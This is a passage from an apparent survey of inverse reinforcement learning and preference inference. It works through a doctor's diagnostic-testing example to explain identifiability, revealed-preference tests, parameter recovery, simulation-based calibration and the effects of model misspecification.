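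The usual remedy is a normalisation, which fixes some rewards by assumption. The economists Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that if the analyst fixes the reward of one action in every situation, for example by setting "do nothing" to zero, all the other rewards can be recovered. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward of a chosen policy. Domain knowledge can make a normalisation sensible, but the analyst cannot test it against the data. Some questions can be answered without one. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the environment stays the same. An analyst could therefore say how much worse a new testing protocol is by the doctor's own preferences without knowing her rewards.

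Preferences are easier to identify in inverse active sensing than in the general problem, because it allows only a few weights and applies them at every belief. The logarithmic rewards would require a different penalty for the same test at each belief, which the loss function doesn't allow. This relies on the assumption that the same few weights describe the doctor's preferences at every belief.

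### When the agent's model of the world is unknown

So far, the analyst has also assumed she knows how the agent thinks the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop that assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* and keep the others. Their analyst knows what the agent wants and sees the results of every action, and the agent's beliefs about those results are correct. Even so, the agent's choice in a new situation may be impossible to predict.

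The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, so that as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the data, 40% of patients have the blood pressure the doctors want. Half of these patients recover with A, and all of them recover with B. Among the other 60%, a third recover whichever treatment they get. The AI therefore prefers B.

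The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone the desired blood pressure. B is still better for the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, which adds 0.2 to its overall advantage. But the data contain nothing about how the other 60% respond to treatment once a drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI may believe that all of them would recover with B and none with A, or the reverse. It could therefore put B's overall advantage anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the data equally well. Under one, the AI expects 80% of the new patients to recover with B and 20% with A. Under the other, it expects 40% with B and 80% with A.

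Bellot and colleagues also show exactly when an analyst can rule out an action after a change fixes a variable at a known value. In the example, the analyst could safely predict B if its advantage among patients who naturally have the desired blood pressure outweighed the share who do not. Observing the agent in more environments tightens the limits. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the analyst cannot rule out any action.

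Weaker assumptions about the AI widen the range. If its beliefs may differ from the observed frequencies by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. The AI may also have learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If its notion agrees with the measurement in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement indicates health, the lower limit is −0.64. If the analyst knows nothing about how the two are related, the limit is −1, the lowest value possible, and the AI's past choices don't help predict its next one.

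## Which observations tell the candidates apart

Many of these ambiguities arise because the analyst has watched the doctor under only one set of conditions. The careful, skilled and unhurried doctors of the previous section all stopped at 95%, so their diagnoses looked alike. If the analyst could follow one doctor into a ward where errors do more harm, the doctor's skill and the value of her time would stay the same, but her threshold would move by an amount that depends on her preferences.

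### One agent in several settings

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy build a method on this idea in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An agent works in at least two settings that differ only in the penalties for errors. For each setting, the analyst knows how common each condition is and how often the agent gives each answer when each condition is true. She doesn't know which tests the agent ran, how accurate they were or how long they took. The method requires much less information than inverse active sensing, except that the analyst also has to know the true diagnosis, which in a hospital may mean waiting for the patient's later history.

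The method first tests whether any penalties could make the agent's behaviour optimal, then identifies which ones could. It uses two conditions that economists developed to study attention. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin published one, and Caplin and Mark Dean the other, both in 2015.

The answer condition, which economists call "no improving action switches", applies within each setting. For every answer a and every alternative b,

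Σ over true conditions x of P(x given answer a) × (loss from a − loss from b) ≤ 0

Suppose half the patients in an ordinary ward are infected, and the doctor correctly identifies 90% of the infected patients and 90% of the uninfected ones. Then 90% of the patients she calls infected are infected. Switching all of those answers to "no infection" would correct the 10% that are false alarms but turn the other 90% into missed infections. If that switch would not be an improvement, a missed infection must be at least one ninth as bad as a false alarm. Likewise, if switching all her "no infection" answers to "infected" would not be an improvement, a missed infection can be at most nine times as bad as a false alarm.

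The exchange condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares the doctor's strategies across wards. A strategy here is a complete plan for when to stop testing and what answer to give. The analyst imagines exchanging the strategies within any group of wards, so that each ward gets another's, and lets the doctor reinterpret each strategy's answers in whatever way suits the new ward's penalties. The condition fails if any such exchange would lower the total loss from errors.

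### An example that passes and one that fails

Suppose a doctor learns at a rate of k = 1 per hour and her time costs $100 an hour. She values either kind of error at $1,330 in the ordinary ward and $2,480 in intensive care. By the earlier formula, she stops gathering evidence at 90% confidence in the ordinary ward and 95% in intensive care, so her error rates are 10% and 5%.

An analyst who knows the penalties can check the exchange condition directly. For one patient in each ward, the expected loss from errors is 0.10 × $1,330 + 0.05 × $2,480 = $257. Exchanging the strategies would raise it to 0.05 × $1,330 + 0.10 × $2,480 = $314.50, so the record satisfies the condition.

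Now suppose the error rates are the other way round, with 5% in the ordinary ward and 10% in intensive care. The doctor loses $314.50 and could save $57.50 by swapping the strategies she uses in the two wards. She would still use each strategy once, so the total cost of gathering evidence would be the same, and no optimal doctor with these penalties would produce this record.

An analyst who did not know the penalties could still explain it by supposing that errors were worse in the ordinary ward. In general, the conditions rule out very little when both the penalties and the cost of evidence are unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* points out that a doctor who was indifferent between all outcomes, and for whom evidence was free, would satisfy both conditions whatever she did. It therefore requires the inequalities to hold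 by some positive margin. This excludes the indifferent doctor, but if the penalties have no upper limit, the analyst can enlarge any margin by multiplying them all by the same number.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives a stricter test for an agent whose capacity to learn is fixed, rather than one who can get more information by using more resources. The test implies both conditions and rules out some records that satisfy them. The doctor who satisfied both conditions would fail it, because if the more accurate strategy was within her capacity and required no extra resources, she should have used it in both wards.

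### Why the conditions are necessary and sufficient

An optimal doctor satisfies the conditions. In each ward, the total loss from errors and gathering evidence is no higher under her strategy than it would be under any strategy she uses in another ward. Adding these inequalities around a cycle of wards cancels the evidence terms and leaves the exchange condition. Because the doctor's answers contain less information than her beliefs, an analyst who sees only the answers may overestimate how badly a strategy borrowed from another ward would perform. This error can only make the condition easier to satisfy.

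Conversely, if a set of penalties satisfies both conditions, the analyst can construct a doctor who fits the record by assuming that each answer conveys everything the doctor had learned. For example, if 90% of the patients she calls infected are infected, she was 90% sure each time she gave that answer. The answer condition guarantees that her answers are best given those beliefs.

The exchange condition implies that the existing match of strategies to wards has the lowest possible total loss, so it solves an assignment problem, like matching factories to sites. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that linear programming can solve such problems. The solution includes a price for each strategy, and at these prices no ward would do better by switching strategies. The prices serve as the costs of gathering the evidence.

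Solving for the prices also reduces computation. With 100 settings, there are about 10^30 groups of settings around which strategies could pass, but an analyst who treats the prices as unknowns needs only 9,900 pairwise comparisons. She never has to solve the agent's planning problem, which was the slow step in the random-walk sampler.

In this result, "optimal" means only best among the strategies in the record, so a doctor who is somewhat hasty in every ward can pass. For example, the doctor who stops at 90% and 95% would also pass if her true penalties were $1,700 and $5,000, although she should then wait for about 92% and 98%. With only one ward, there is no other strategy to compare, so any cost of evidence fits.

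The result is a set of penalties that all explain the record equally well. Observing more settings shrinks this set because each setting adds comparisons, but observing more patients doesn't reduce it to a single member, since Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's main theorem already assumes unlimited data in each setting.

### What decision times add

In the version for sequential testing, the analyst also knows the agent's average decision time in each setting, and that evidence costs the same at every step. She can therefore measure penalties in hours of testing. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also assume that the agent uses fixed thresholds, and that each setting's break-even belief lies between the two thresholds used in every other setting. A doctor who borrowed a strategy from another ward would then have no reason to change the answers it gives, and the analyst can calculate the doctor's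 expected losses from the observed error rates alone.

In the example, the doctor spends an average of 1.76 hours per case in the ordinary ward and 2.65 hours in intensive care. Another 0.89 hours per case in the ordinary ward would prevent five errors in every hundred cases. She doesn't spend that time, so she values avoiding an error there at no more than 0.89 ÷ 0.05 = 17.8 hours, or $1,780. She does spend it in intensive care, so she values avoiding an error there at $1,780 or more. The true values were $1,330 and $2,480.

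Observing her in a third ward, where she stops at 99%, would narrow the range for intensive care. There she takes 4.50 hours and is wrong 1% of the time, so an error in intensive care costs her at most (4.50 − 2.65) ÷ 0.04 = 46.3 hours, or $4,630. This calculation doesn't require the information rate. Paperwork no longer distorts the estimate either if it adds the same time to every case, because that time cancels out in the subtraction.

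Decision times also let an analyst reject a record without knowing any penalties. Suppose the doctor had needed only 1.5 hours in intensive care to reach her error rate of 5%. Her strategy there would have been both faster and more accurate than her strategy in the ordinary ward, so for any positive penalty she should have used it in both places. Before rejecting the record, the analyst should check whether the intensive care patients were easier to diagnose or the equipment was better, because the theorem assumes that neither is true.

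A related theorem covers an agent who searches several places for a hidden object. The analyst infers the cost of searching each place from how often, on average, the agent looks there in each setting.

### Simulations and error bounds

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy first simulated an optimal agent in three settings with two possible answers. The penalties for the two errors, measured in steps of testing, were 2 and 2.5 in the first setting, 4 and 3 in the second, and 6 and 6 in the third. With 100,000 simulated episodes, the true penalties lay inside the estimated set, as the theorem predicts.

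The larger simulation had four possible answers and 100 settings, with 1,200 penalties to estimate, each drawn at random between 4 and 10. The method's single estimate was the set of penalties that satisfied the exchange inequalities by the widest total margin, after a deduction for large penalties. With 10 million episodes, the best estimate had an error of 4.2% relative to the size of the true penalties, which the paper describes as up to 95% accuracy. This is much lower than the error of about 24% from guessing 7 for every penalty.

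The 4.2% error is still a best case, because the agent was exactly optimal and 4.2% was the lowest error over a range of deduction sizes. Finding the best size required the true penalties, which an analyst of real records would not have.

With limited data, an optimal agent may fail the conditions by chance and a suboptimal one may pass. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the probability of a wrong verdict, starting from even odds that the agent is optimal. For two answers, M settings and K episodes for each true condition in each setting, their bound reduces to

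probability of a wrong verdict ≤ 4M × exp(−K × ε ÷ (2M))

Here ε is the smallest change to the observed choice frequencies, measured as a sum of squares, that would reverse the verdict.

For the doctor who passed with known penalties, the verdict would reverse if both error rates were 7.5%. Each of the eight choice frequencies would have to move by 0.025, so ε is 8 × 0.025² = 0.005. To bring the bound down to 5%, the analyst needs about 4,100 infected and 4,100 healthy patients in each ward. A standard comparison of error rates of 5% and 10% needs only about 600 patients per ward for similar protection, so the bound is safe but very conservative. To use the similar bound for the version with decision times, the analyst must also know the longest time the agent could take.

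### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

An analyst with only one ward can still choose which patients to study. Laidlaw and Russell work out which decisions reveal an agent's error weights when the penalties never change. In their example, a doctor makes a single yes-or-no decision about treatment. Let c be her weight on treating a healthy patient and 1 − c her weight on leaving an infected one untreated. She treats whenever the probability of infection is at least c, so finding her threshold gives her weights. If she minds a missed infection three times as much as an unnecessary treatment, c is 0.25.

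If every patient is either certainly infected or certainly healthy, a doctor with c = 0.25 and a doctor with c = 0.75 make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can tell such doctors apart in this case, however many decisions it uses. In their example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, but people who weigh freedom and public health differently may disagree about one who has symptoms and no test result.

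When there is uncertainty, the analyst needs at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below. Suppose a share f of patients have a probability of infection between c and c + 0.05, and another share f between c − 0.05 and c. The chance that m patients include none from one of these bands is at most e^(−mf), so the chance of missing either is at most 2e^(−mf). To locate c within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the analyst therefore needs

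m ≥ ln(40) ÷ f

patients. With f = 5%, that is 74 patients. If clear-cut cases make up most of the record and f is 0.5%, it is 738. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Even then, an estimate of 0.25 ± 0.05 means that a missed infection counts between 2.3 and 4 times as much as a false alarm.

These numbers are small because of the strong assumptions that the doctor always minimises her expected loss and that the analyst knows every patient's probability of infection. If she instead chooses by softmax, her decisions are almost random for patients whose probability of infection is close to her threshold, so the analyst needs many such patients to average out the noise.

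### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who uses the best rule available to her but ignores some of the information. Suppose she looks only at whether the patient has a fever. Among patients with a fever, 40% are infected, but a blood marker would divide them into two equal groups with infection probabilities of 70% and 10%. She treats them all. An analyst who assumes she reads the marker will see her treating patients with a 10% chance of infection and conclude that she minds a missed infection at least nine times as much as a false alarm. An analyst who knows she ignores the marker can conclude only that she minds a missed infection at least 1.5 times as much.

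If the analyst knows what information the doctor ignores, she can recalculate each probability without it, and she needs no more patients than before. Otherwise, patients whose signs conflict can help her find out what the doctor ignores. For example, no threshold on probabilities calculated from all the information would lead a doctor to treat feverish patients at 10% but leave untreated patients without a fever whose marker puts them at 30%.

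Finding out takes more data, because the number of patients needed now grows with 1 ÷ (error)² instead of 1 ÷ error, so halving the error takes about four times as many patients. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might use, and the theorem needs a technical condition that keeps two kinds of rule from resembling each other too closely. If the doctor relies on only a few pieces of information, the number of patients grows only logarithmically with the number of pieces in the file.

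Assuming that the doctor is close to optimal is not enough to infer her weights. If few patients have probabilities between 25% and 75%, a doctor with c = 0.75 loses very little by using a threshold of 25%. She is nearly optimal, yet she behaves exactly like an optimal doctor with c = 0.25. The analyst has to know something about what kind of errors she makes, as well as how much she loses by them.

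The method can also compare groups of patients. If an analyst estimates c separately for insured and uninsured patients and gets different values, the doctor may be applying different standards. Treatment rates alone are less informative, because infection may be more common in one group than in the other.

### What to vary in a study

A change in error penalties is most useful when the analyst knows its size in money. Suppose a hospital charges its doctors $1,000 for each error, on top of the weight they already give it. The careful doctor, who put an error at $2,480 and an hour at $100, would raise her threshold from 95% to 96.6%. The unhurried doctor, with $1,240 and $50, would raise hers from 95% to 97.4%, because the charge is larger relative to her other costs. The two were indistinguishable before the charge, but their average decision times would now be 3.1 and 3.4 hours. Because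 times vary so much from patient to patient, the analyst would need about 750 patients per doctor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their error rates would be 3.4% and 2.6%, and detecting that difference equally reliably would take about 6,500 patients per doctor.

Where changing the penalties would be impractical or unethical, the analyst can change the cost of evidence instead. Halving that cost has the same effect on an optimal agent's threshold as doubling the penalties. Changing the cost also helps identify a doctor who follows a fixed rule, because her threshold won't move. Some experiments with human participants change the cost of time for similar reasons.

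Varying the starting beliefs helps fill gaps in the record. When patients started at 20%, the doctor's belief jumped from 50% to 80%, so her threshold could be anywhere in between. A patient who starts at 33% goes to 67% after one positive result. The optimal doctor from the earlier example would name the infection at 67%, so her threshold must be between 50% and 67%.

The analyst still has to know what the doctor initially believes. If she overestimates the odds of infection by a factor of two in every clinic, observing more clinics won't distinguish her mistake from a greater fear of missing infections. Telling her the infection rate may correct her mistake if she believes and uses the figure.

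Changes in difficulty show whether a threshold adapts to the quality of the evidence. When information arrives more slowly, an optimal doctor lowers her threshold and a rule-follower does not. Difficulty should vary separately from the penalties. Intensive care patients, for example, may be easier or harder to diagnose than others, in which case a comparison between wards would mix the two effects. An experimenter can avoid this by randomly assigning cases to high or low penalties. An analyst working from existing records has to look for a similar situation, such as a change in a hospital's penalties that left its patients and equipment the same.

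## What simulated episodes are used for and what they show

With a simulated doctor, an analyst can compare her estimates of the doctor's weights with the true ones, because she chose them herself. Nobody knows a real doctor's true weights. Researchers call this test parameter recovery. Simulated episodes can also be used to train a fast approximation of a slow calculation, or to check whether a model fitted to real records would generate similar ones. A model can pass this last check and fail parameter recovery, or the reverse. *cpm*, which describes a software library for computational psychiatry, lists the two as separate questions for simulation to answer.

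### Recovering known weights

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) advise analysts to simulate data with known parameter values, fit the model to those data, and compare the fitted values with the true ones.

Jarrett and van der Schaar do this for a doctor who checks patients before surgery for conditions that could complicate it. She has one test, and her accuracy weights are 0.75 for missing such a condition and 0.25 for a false alarm. They simulated 300 episodes with an inverse temperature of 10 and ran their random-walk sampler on them. The posterior peaked at the true weights. When they simulated doctors with other inverse temperatures, it peaked at the true inverse temperature too. They present these results as plots, without error figures.

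The next example is about detecting prescription bias. Two tests detect the same disease, and one hospital secretly favours the first, giving that test a lower cost weight. From 300 episodes at that hospital and 1,000 from the rest of its network, the method estimated unequal weights at the hospital and roughly equal ones elsewhere. The simulated doctors were optimal apart from softmax noise, as the analyst assumed, so the false bias that a greedy doctor's threshold term can create could not appear.

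The simulated patients were also unusually informative. Jarrett and van der Schaar drew the starting beliefs at random from the whole range of possibilities, whereas a real clinic may see mostly low-risk patients. Suppose the analyst uses only the final answers, and the doctor gives each one at her starting belief. By a rough calculation, if 300 starting beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the 95% range for the ratio of the two weights is about 2.5 to 3.7 when the true value is 3. If all 300 patients have less than a 10% chance of the condition, the range widens to about 0.8 to 11. Jarrett and van der Schaar acknowledge that a single constant starting belief may provide too little variation for meaningful estimates.

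A recovery test can be too reassuring if it uses far more episodes than the real record contains. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* simulated participants with known values of six parameters. With 25,000 trials per participant, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97 for all six. With 200 trials, as in one of the real experiments, it fell to 0.85 for a measure of metacognition (how well people judge their own answers) and stayed above 0.98 for the other five.

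Wilson and Collins recommend plotting recovered values against true ones, because a single correlation can hide a range in which recovery fails. In their example, an agent learns which of two options pays more often. With 1,000 trials, they recovered its inverse temperature well between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. An agent that already takes the better option almost every time behaves much the same if its inverse temperature doubles. Wilson and Collins also advise checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones were not. Such a correlation means the parameters trade off in the fit, and a similar correlation in real data could be an artefact.

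### Checking the width of the posterior

Recovering one set of weights is weak evidence even about the method. A correct 90% interval misses the truth one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't reveal a mistake, while a faulty method with intervals that are far too wide would hardly ever miss. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, make this objection and propose a test that covers the whole prior. For the doctor, it works like this:

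1. Draw a set of weights from the prior.
2. Simulate a record from a doctor with those weights.
3. Compute the posterior from that record and take, say, 99 samples from it.
4. Count how many of the 99 samples lie below the true weight.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the computation is correct, the true weight and the 99 samples come from the same distribution given the record. The true weight is then equally likely to hold any rank among the samples, so the counts should be spread evenly from 0 to 99.

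The shape of the plot helps diagnose a fault. If the posteriors are bell-shaped but half as wide as they should be, the highest and lowest tenths of the counts together contain 52% of the cases instead of 20%, and the plot is U-shaped. If the posteriors are twice as wide as they should be, those tenths contain only 1%, and the plot has a hump in the middle. A slope means the estimates are too high or too low on average.

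Successive samples from the random-walk sampler are correlated, which can produce high bars at the ends of this test's plot even when the posterior is correct. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only samples that are far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent. The grid also creates ties, because a sampled weight of 0.75 may exactly equal the true one. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) handle ties by choosing the true weight's place at random among the tied positions.

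Modrák and colleagues also fix a more serious weakness in the test. A program that ignored the record and always returned the prior would pass, because the true weights and the samples would all be draws from the prior. They therefore compare likelihoods as well as weights, computing how probable the record is under the true weights and under each sample. The record would usually be more probable under the true weights than under random draws from the prior, so the counts would cluster at one end and the program would fail.

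An average over the whole prior can still hide a problem in one part of it. The sampler might overestimate the weights for consistent doctors and underestimate them for erratic ones, and the two errors could cancel in the plot. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore focus the test on parameter values that are plausible given the observed data. They draw parameters from the posterior for the real data, simulate new data from them, fit the model to the real and simulated data together, and count as before. In one of their examples, with 50 groups of five observations, the ordinary test missed a fault that the new version detected.

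A calibration test takes a lot of computation because the random walk solves the doctor's decision problem about 1,300 times for each record. A test with 1,000 simulated records would need about 1.3 million solutions.

### A network that stands in for the agent

Straub and colleagues use the pre-trained network described earlier to avoid repeated solving. One of their tasks is throwing a bean bag at a target. The thrower sees the distance imperfectly, combines what she sees with her expectations about where targets tend to be, and chooses how far to aim. Her throw then lands a little off. For most cost functions, no formula gives her best aim.

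Straub and colleagues use simulation to train a network to find the aim that minimizes a thrower's average cost. They draw random values for her expectations, perception, motor noise and costs, along with a noisy observation of the target. The network proposes an aim. They then simulate target distances that she would consider plausible and throws scattered around that aim, calculate her average cost, and adjust the network to reduce it. The procedure needs no solved examples because the network is trained directly on her cost function. Training for 500,000 steps took ten minutes. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a person with 60 throws then took about ten seconds.

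The exact solution is known for a squared-error cost, so they could compare the method with it. They simulated 100 people with 60 trials each. The estimated prior mean, which is roughly the distance at which a person expects targets, had a mean squared error of 0.10 with either method. This is a typical error of about 0.3, on true values between 2 and 5. They gave the method the correct level of perceptual noise, because behaviour depends almost entirely on the ratio between that noise and the spread of the person's expectations.

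Recovery was much worse when effort was also penalized. Someone who throws short may expect near targets or may be saving effort. With the effort weight unknown, the mean squared error in the prior mean rose to 0.74 with the exact solution and 0.77 with the network. Guessing 3.5, the midpoint of the true range, for everyone would have given an error of 0.75. The exact solution did about as poorly as the network, so the network did not cause the poor recovery.

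For the effort weight, the paper's table gives a squared error of 0.000897 with the exact solution and 0.00897 with the network. The repeated digits suggest a misplaced decimal point, as does the text's statement that the two sets of posteriors match. If the figures are right, the network's typical error was about 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the exact solution, on a weight that varied between 0.5 and 1.

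Varying the noise helps here, as it did with the radiologist's measurements. Straub and colleagues simulated 45 trials at each of two levels of perceptual noise and estimated both the prior mean and the effort weight with good precision. Simulating all 90 trials at just one of the levels gave wider posteriors and a stronger trade-off between the two parameters. This comparison used only one set of true values, but it suggests a fairly short experiment could be enough.

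### Recovery in a shopping task

*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery in a longer sequence of decisions. In the study, 400 older adults took a screening test for cognitive problems in which they told an assessor how to move through a supermarket and what to buy. A language model turned the transcripts into steps on a grid. The researchers estimated how consistently each person chose useful steps, along with four measures of effort: speaking time, number of characters, turns of dialogue and length of pauses.

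The consistency measure corresponds to the inverse temperature in softmax choice. Kang and colleagues fixed the rewards in advance (for example, 1 for buying a target item and −0.02 for each step). Their model therefore describes how reliably people pursue the task's goals, not which goals they have.

The simulated participants' five parameters varied independently. When one true parameter rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same, its estimate rose by 0.70 to 0.97 standard deviations. Changes in the choice parameters hardly affected the estimates of the effort parameters, and vice versa. The pattern held with 30% of the effort measurements removed, and also with extra noise.

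The lack of interference is partly built into the model. Its log-likelihood is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the choices and the consistency parameter, and another that depends only on the effort signals and their parameters. If the simulated participant speaks for longer but takes the same steps, the estimate of consistency can't change. In real people, one underlying problem might cause both hesitation and wrong turns, and simulations that vary the parameters independently don't test how well the model would handle that.

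In another simulation, Kang and colleagues constructed pairs of participants with different parameters but, on average, the same total speaking time, pauses and so on. These totals distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The consistency parameter scored 0.93, and all five parameters together scored 0.996. The totals were bound to fail because the researchers had deliberately matched them, but the test does show that the model can detect differences that do not appear in the totals. The model recovered individuals' parameters less accurately, with correlations of only 0.54 to 0.74 between true and recovered values.

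The diagnoses of real participants provide separate evidence. Among 68 people held out from training, the five parameters distinguished those with cognitive impairment from the others with a score of 0.67, the same score as 14 simple route statistics. Adding the parameters to the screening test's clinical score raised its performance from 0.63 to 0.71. So the parameters carry some information about real people, though this doesn't establish that people choose their steps as the model describes.

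### Would the fitted model produce these records?

A posterior predictive check tests the model against the real records. The analyst repeatedly draws weights from the posterior, simulates a doctor with those weights on the same kinds of patients, and compares the results with what the real doctor did, such as the number of tests per patient or the share of patients diagnosed with the infection. If the real figure falls outside almost all the simulated ones, the model is wrong in some way.

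In a simulated episode, the model chooses the doctor's tests instead of following the real record. Most fitting methods, including inverse active sensing, score each choice given the real history up to that point, and a poor model can do well on that score. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which an agent learns which option gives more reward and the options later swap. A model that repeats earlier choices predicts the agent's next choice better than one that responds to the last reward, because consecutive choices tend to be alike. But when the repeating model runs on its own, its choices don't depend on the rewards, so they don't adjust after the swap.

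Passing the check is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as Säilynoja and colleagues point out, the check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it. Different preferences may also pass equally well. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to people's throws, puck slides and reproductions of a force, and they could not distinguish the cost functions using the puck data from their example participant. For the participant in the force task, different cost functions implied very different expectations about the targets.

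Predicting decisions under changed conditions is a harder check on a fitted model. At the original test price, the optimal doctor and the doctor who always waited for two positive results both ran an average of 1.57 tests per patient and diagnosed the infection in 19% of patients. An analyst who fitted the optimal model to the second doctor's decisions would see a perfect match. After the price doubled, the model would predict one test per patient and a diagnosis in 32% of patients, but the second doctor would stay at 1.57 tests and 19%. The analyst could have found the mistake by fitting the model to records from before the price increase and using it to predict those from after.

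### Why recovery cannot validate the forward model

Successful recovery is evidence that the method will estimate a doctor's parameters about as accurately as it did in the simulation if she decides as the forward model describes, has parameters in the range tested, and leaves a record like the simulated ones. The test can't show whether real doctors meet these conditions, because it uses no data from them. Its result would be the same whether or not they follow the model, so it shouldn't change how likely we think it is that they do.

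A recovery test can mislead when the simulator and the fitting method share a false assumption. One analyst assumed that the doctor who wrongly thinks half her patients are infected started from the true rate of 20%, and so put the doctor's threshold much too low. If the analyst ran a recovery test with thousands of simulated doctors, they would all start from 20% as well, because the simulator makes the same assumption as the fitting method. The analyst could recover every simulated threshold correctly and still be wrong about the real doctor.

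Wilson and Collins simulated an agent with a slight preference for the option on the left. When they fitted a model without this bias, they recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature poorly, because the model treated a consistent preference as noise. Adding the bias to the model greatly improved both estimates. They call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", since the process behind real behaviour is probably more complex than any model of it.

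Simulation-based calibration has the same limit. Talts and colleagues say that its guarantee covers only the computation, and Modrák and colleagues say that it can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the real data.

Failing to recover the weights is more informative than succeeding. If the analyst can't recover the weights of a simulated doctor who follows her model exactly, there is a bug, the record is too small or uninformative, or no record of this kind could identify the weights. She should expect the same problem with a real doctor, and the simulation lets her find it before collecting any data.

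To learn what happens when the model is wrong, the analyst has to simulate one kind of agent and fit a model of another kind to its decisions. Jarrett and van der Schaar do this in their last example, where they fit a model that assumes an optimal agent to the decisions of a simulated greedy doctor.

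## What goes wrong when the agent is not optimal

Suppose a doctor's weights make it optimal to stop when she is 90% sure, but she waits until she is 95% sure. Information arrives at a rate of 1 per hour, an hour of her time costs $100, and avoiding an error is worth $1,330 to her. An analyst who assumes she is optimal puts 95% into the threshold formula and gets $2,480, which is 1.87 times the true value.

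The mistake could not be detected from her record. She is wrong in 5% of cases and takes 2.65 hours on average, exactly like an optimal doctor who values an error at $2,480. The full distribution of her decision times is also the same as that doctor's, so a posterior predictive check would not show a problem, and data from more patients would only narrow the posterior around the wrong value.

Her excess caution adds little to her total loss. With errors counted at their real value, her errors and time cost an average of $331 per patient, compared with $309 if she stopped at 90%. She is within 8% of the best she could do, yet the estimate of her error weight is off by 87%. Near the best threshold, a small change in the threshold hardly affects her total loss but changes the implied weight a lot.

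Whether $2,480 is the wrong answer depends on how the analyst uses it. It describes how the doctor behaves under present conditions, but a decision aid based on it would recommend that she keep waiting until 95%, and she would keep losing $23 per patient by her own standards.

### Effective preferences

Jarrett and van der Schaar aim to describe what an agent appears to prioritise, however she actually makes decisions. They define her effective preferences as the weights under which an optimal agent would behave most like her. They neither assume that real agents optimise nor recommend that they should. An analyst can use effective preferences to place a planner, a rule-follower and a short-sighted doctor on the same scale and compare each with medical opinion.

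Their example is a simulated greedy doctor who needs to be surer before giving the second answer than before giving the first. From 300 episodes, they fitted a model that assumes an optimal agent. It assigned a larger accuracy weight to the first answer. This makes sense, because an optimal doctor who particularly wants to avoid missing a condition will diagnose it on weaker evidence. (The published threshold term is the same for both answers, so the simulation presumably used one that varied with her belief.)

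The order of the weights carried over. Jarrett and van der Schaar say the result agrees "at least ordinally" with a supposed medical consensus that the first condition is more important to catch. They do not claim the sizes of the weights are meaningful, and the greedy doctor had no accuracy weights of her own to compare them with.

The inferred weights can even rank the two errors in the wrong order. Suppose a doctor minds a false alarm twice as much as a missed infection, and wrongly believes that half her patients are infected when 20% are. Her answers depend on the weight of a missed infection relative to a false alarm, multiplied by the prior odds of infection as she sees them, so the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An analyst who assumes she knows the true odds of 1 to 4 will infer a weight ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, and will report that she minds missed infections more.

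Jarrett and van der Schaar acknowledge that the mismatch between agent and model "cannot be too large". They point out that an agent who picks tests and answers at random would produce nonsensical results. That case is fairly easy to spot, because the analyst would estimate an inverse temperature near zero, where every set of weights fits equally well. The analyst would not see this sign with a doctor who consistently follows a different plan from the one the model assumes.

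They expect most real strategies to be imperfect approximations to the optimal one, and they regard greedy look-ahead as a one-step approximation. Greedy look-ahead can still mislead an analyst who wants to predict decisions. The greedy doctor from the earlier example has no threshold term, and each test adds 0.03 to her loss. For a patient who starts at 20%, she runs one test and diagnoses the infection if it is positive. An optimal doctor with the same accuracy weights would do this only if a test added between 0.043 and 0.08 to her loss. An analyst who assumes the greedy doctor is optimal would therefore infer a loss per test at least 1.44 times the real one, mistaking her failure to look further ahead for a stronger aversion to testing.

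Now the hospital doubles the price. The analyst doubles the effective cost to at least 0.087 and predicts that the doctor will stop testing these patients. In fact, the test now adds 0.06 to her loss, and she goes on testing as before.

### Which mistakes in the model matter

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want to infer the agent's real preferences, which they say matter a great deal for understanding an expert but not much for training a machine to imitate one. They doubt that anyone will ever write down a model of human behaviour with no misspecification, since that would amount to answering many of the main questions of psychology. So they ask how far an agent can depart from each standard model, such as optimal or softmax choice, before the inferred preferences go wrong. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in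 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), addressed the same question.

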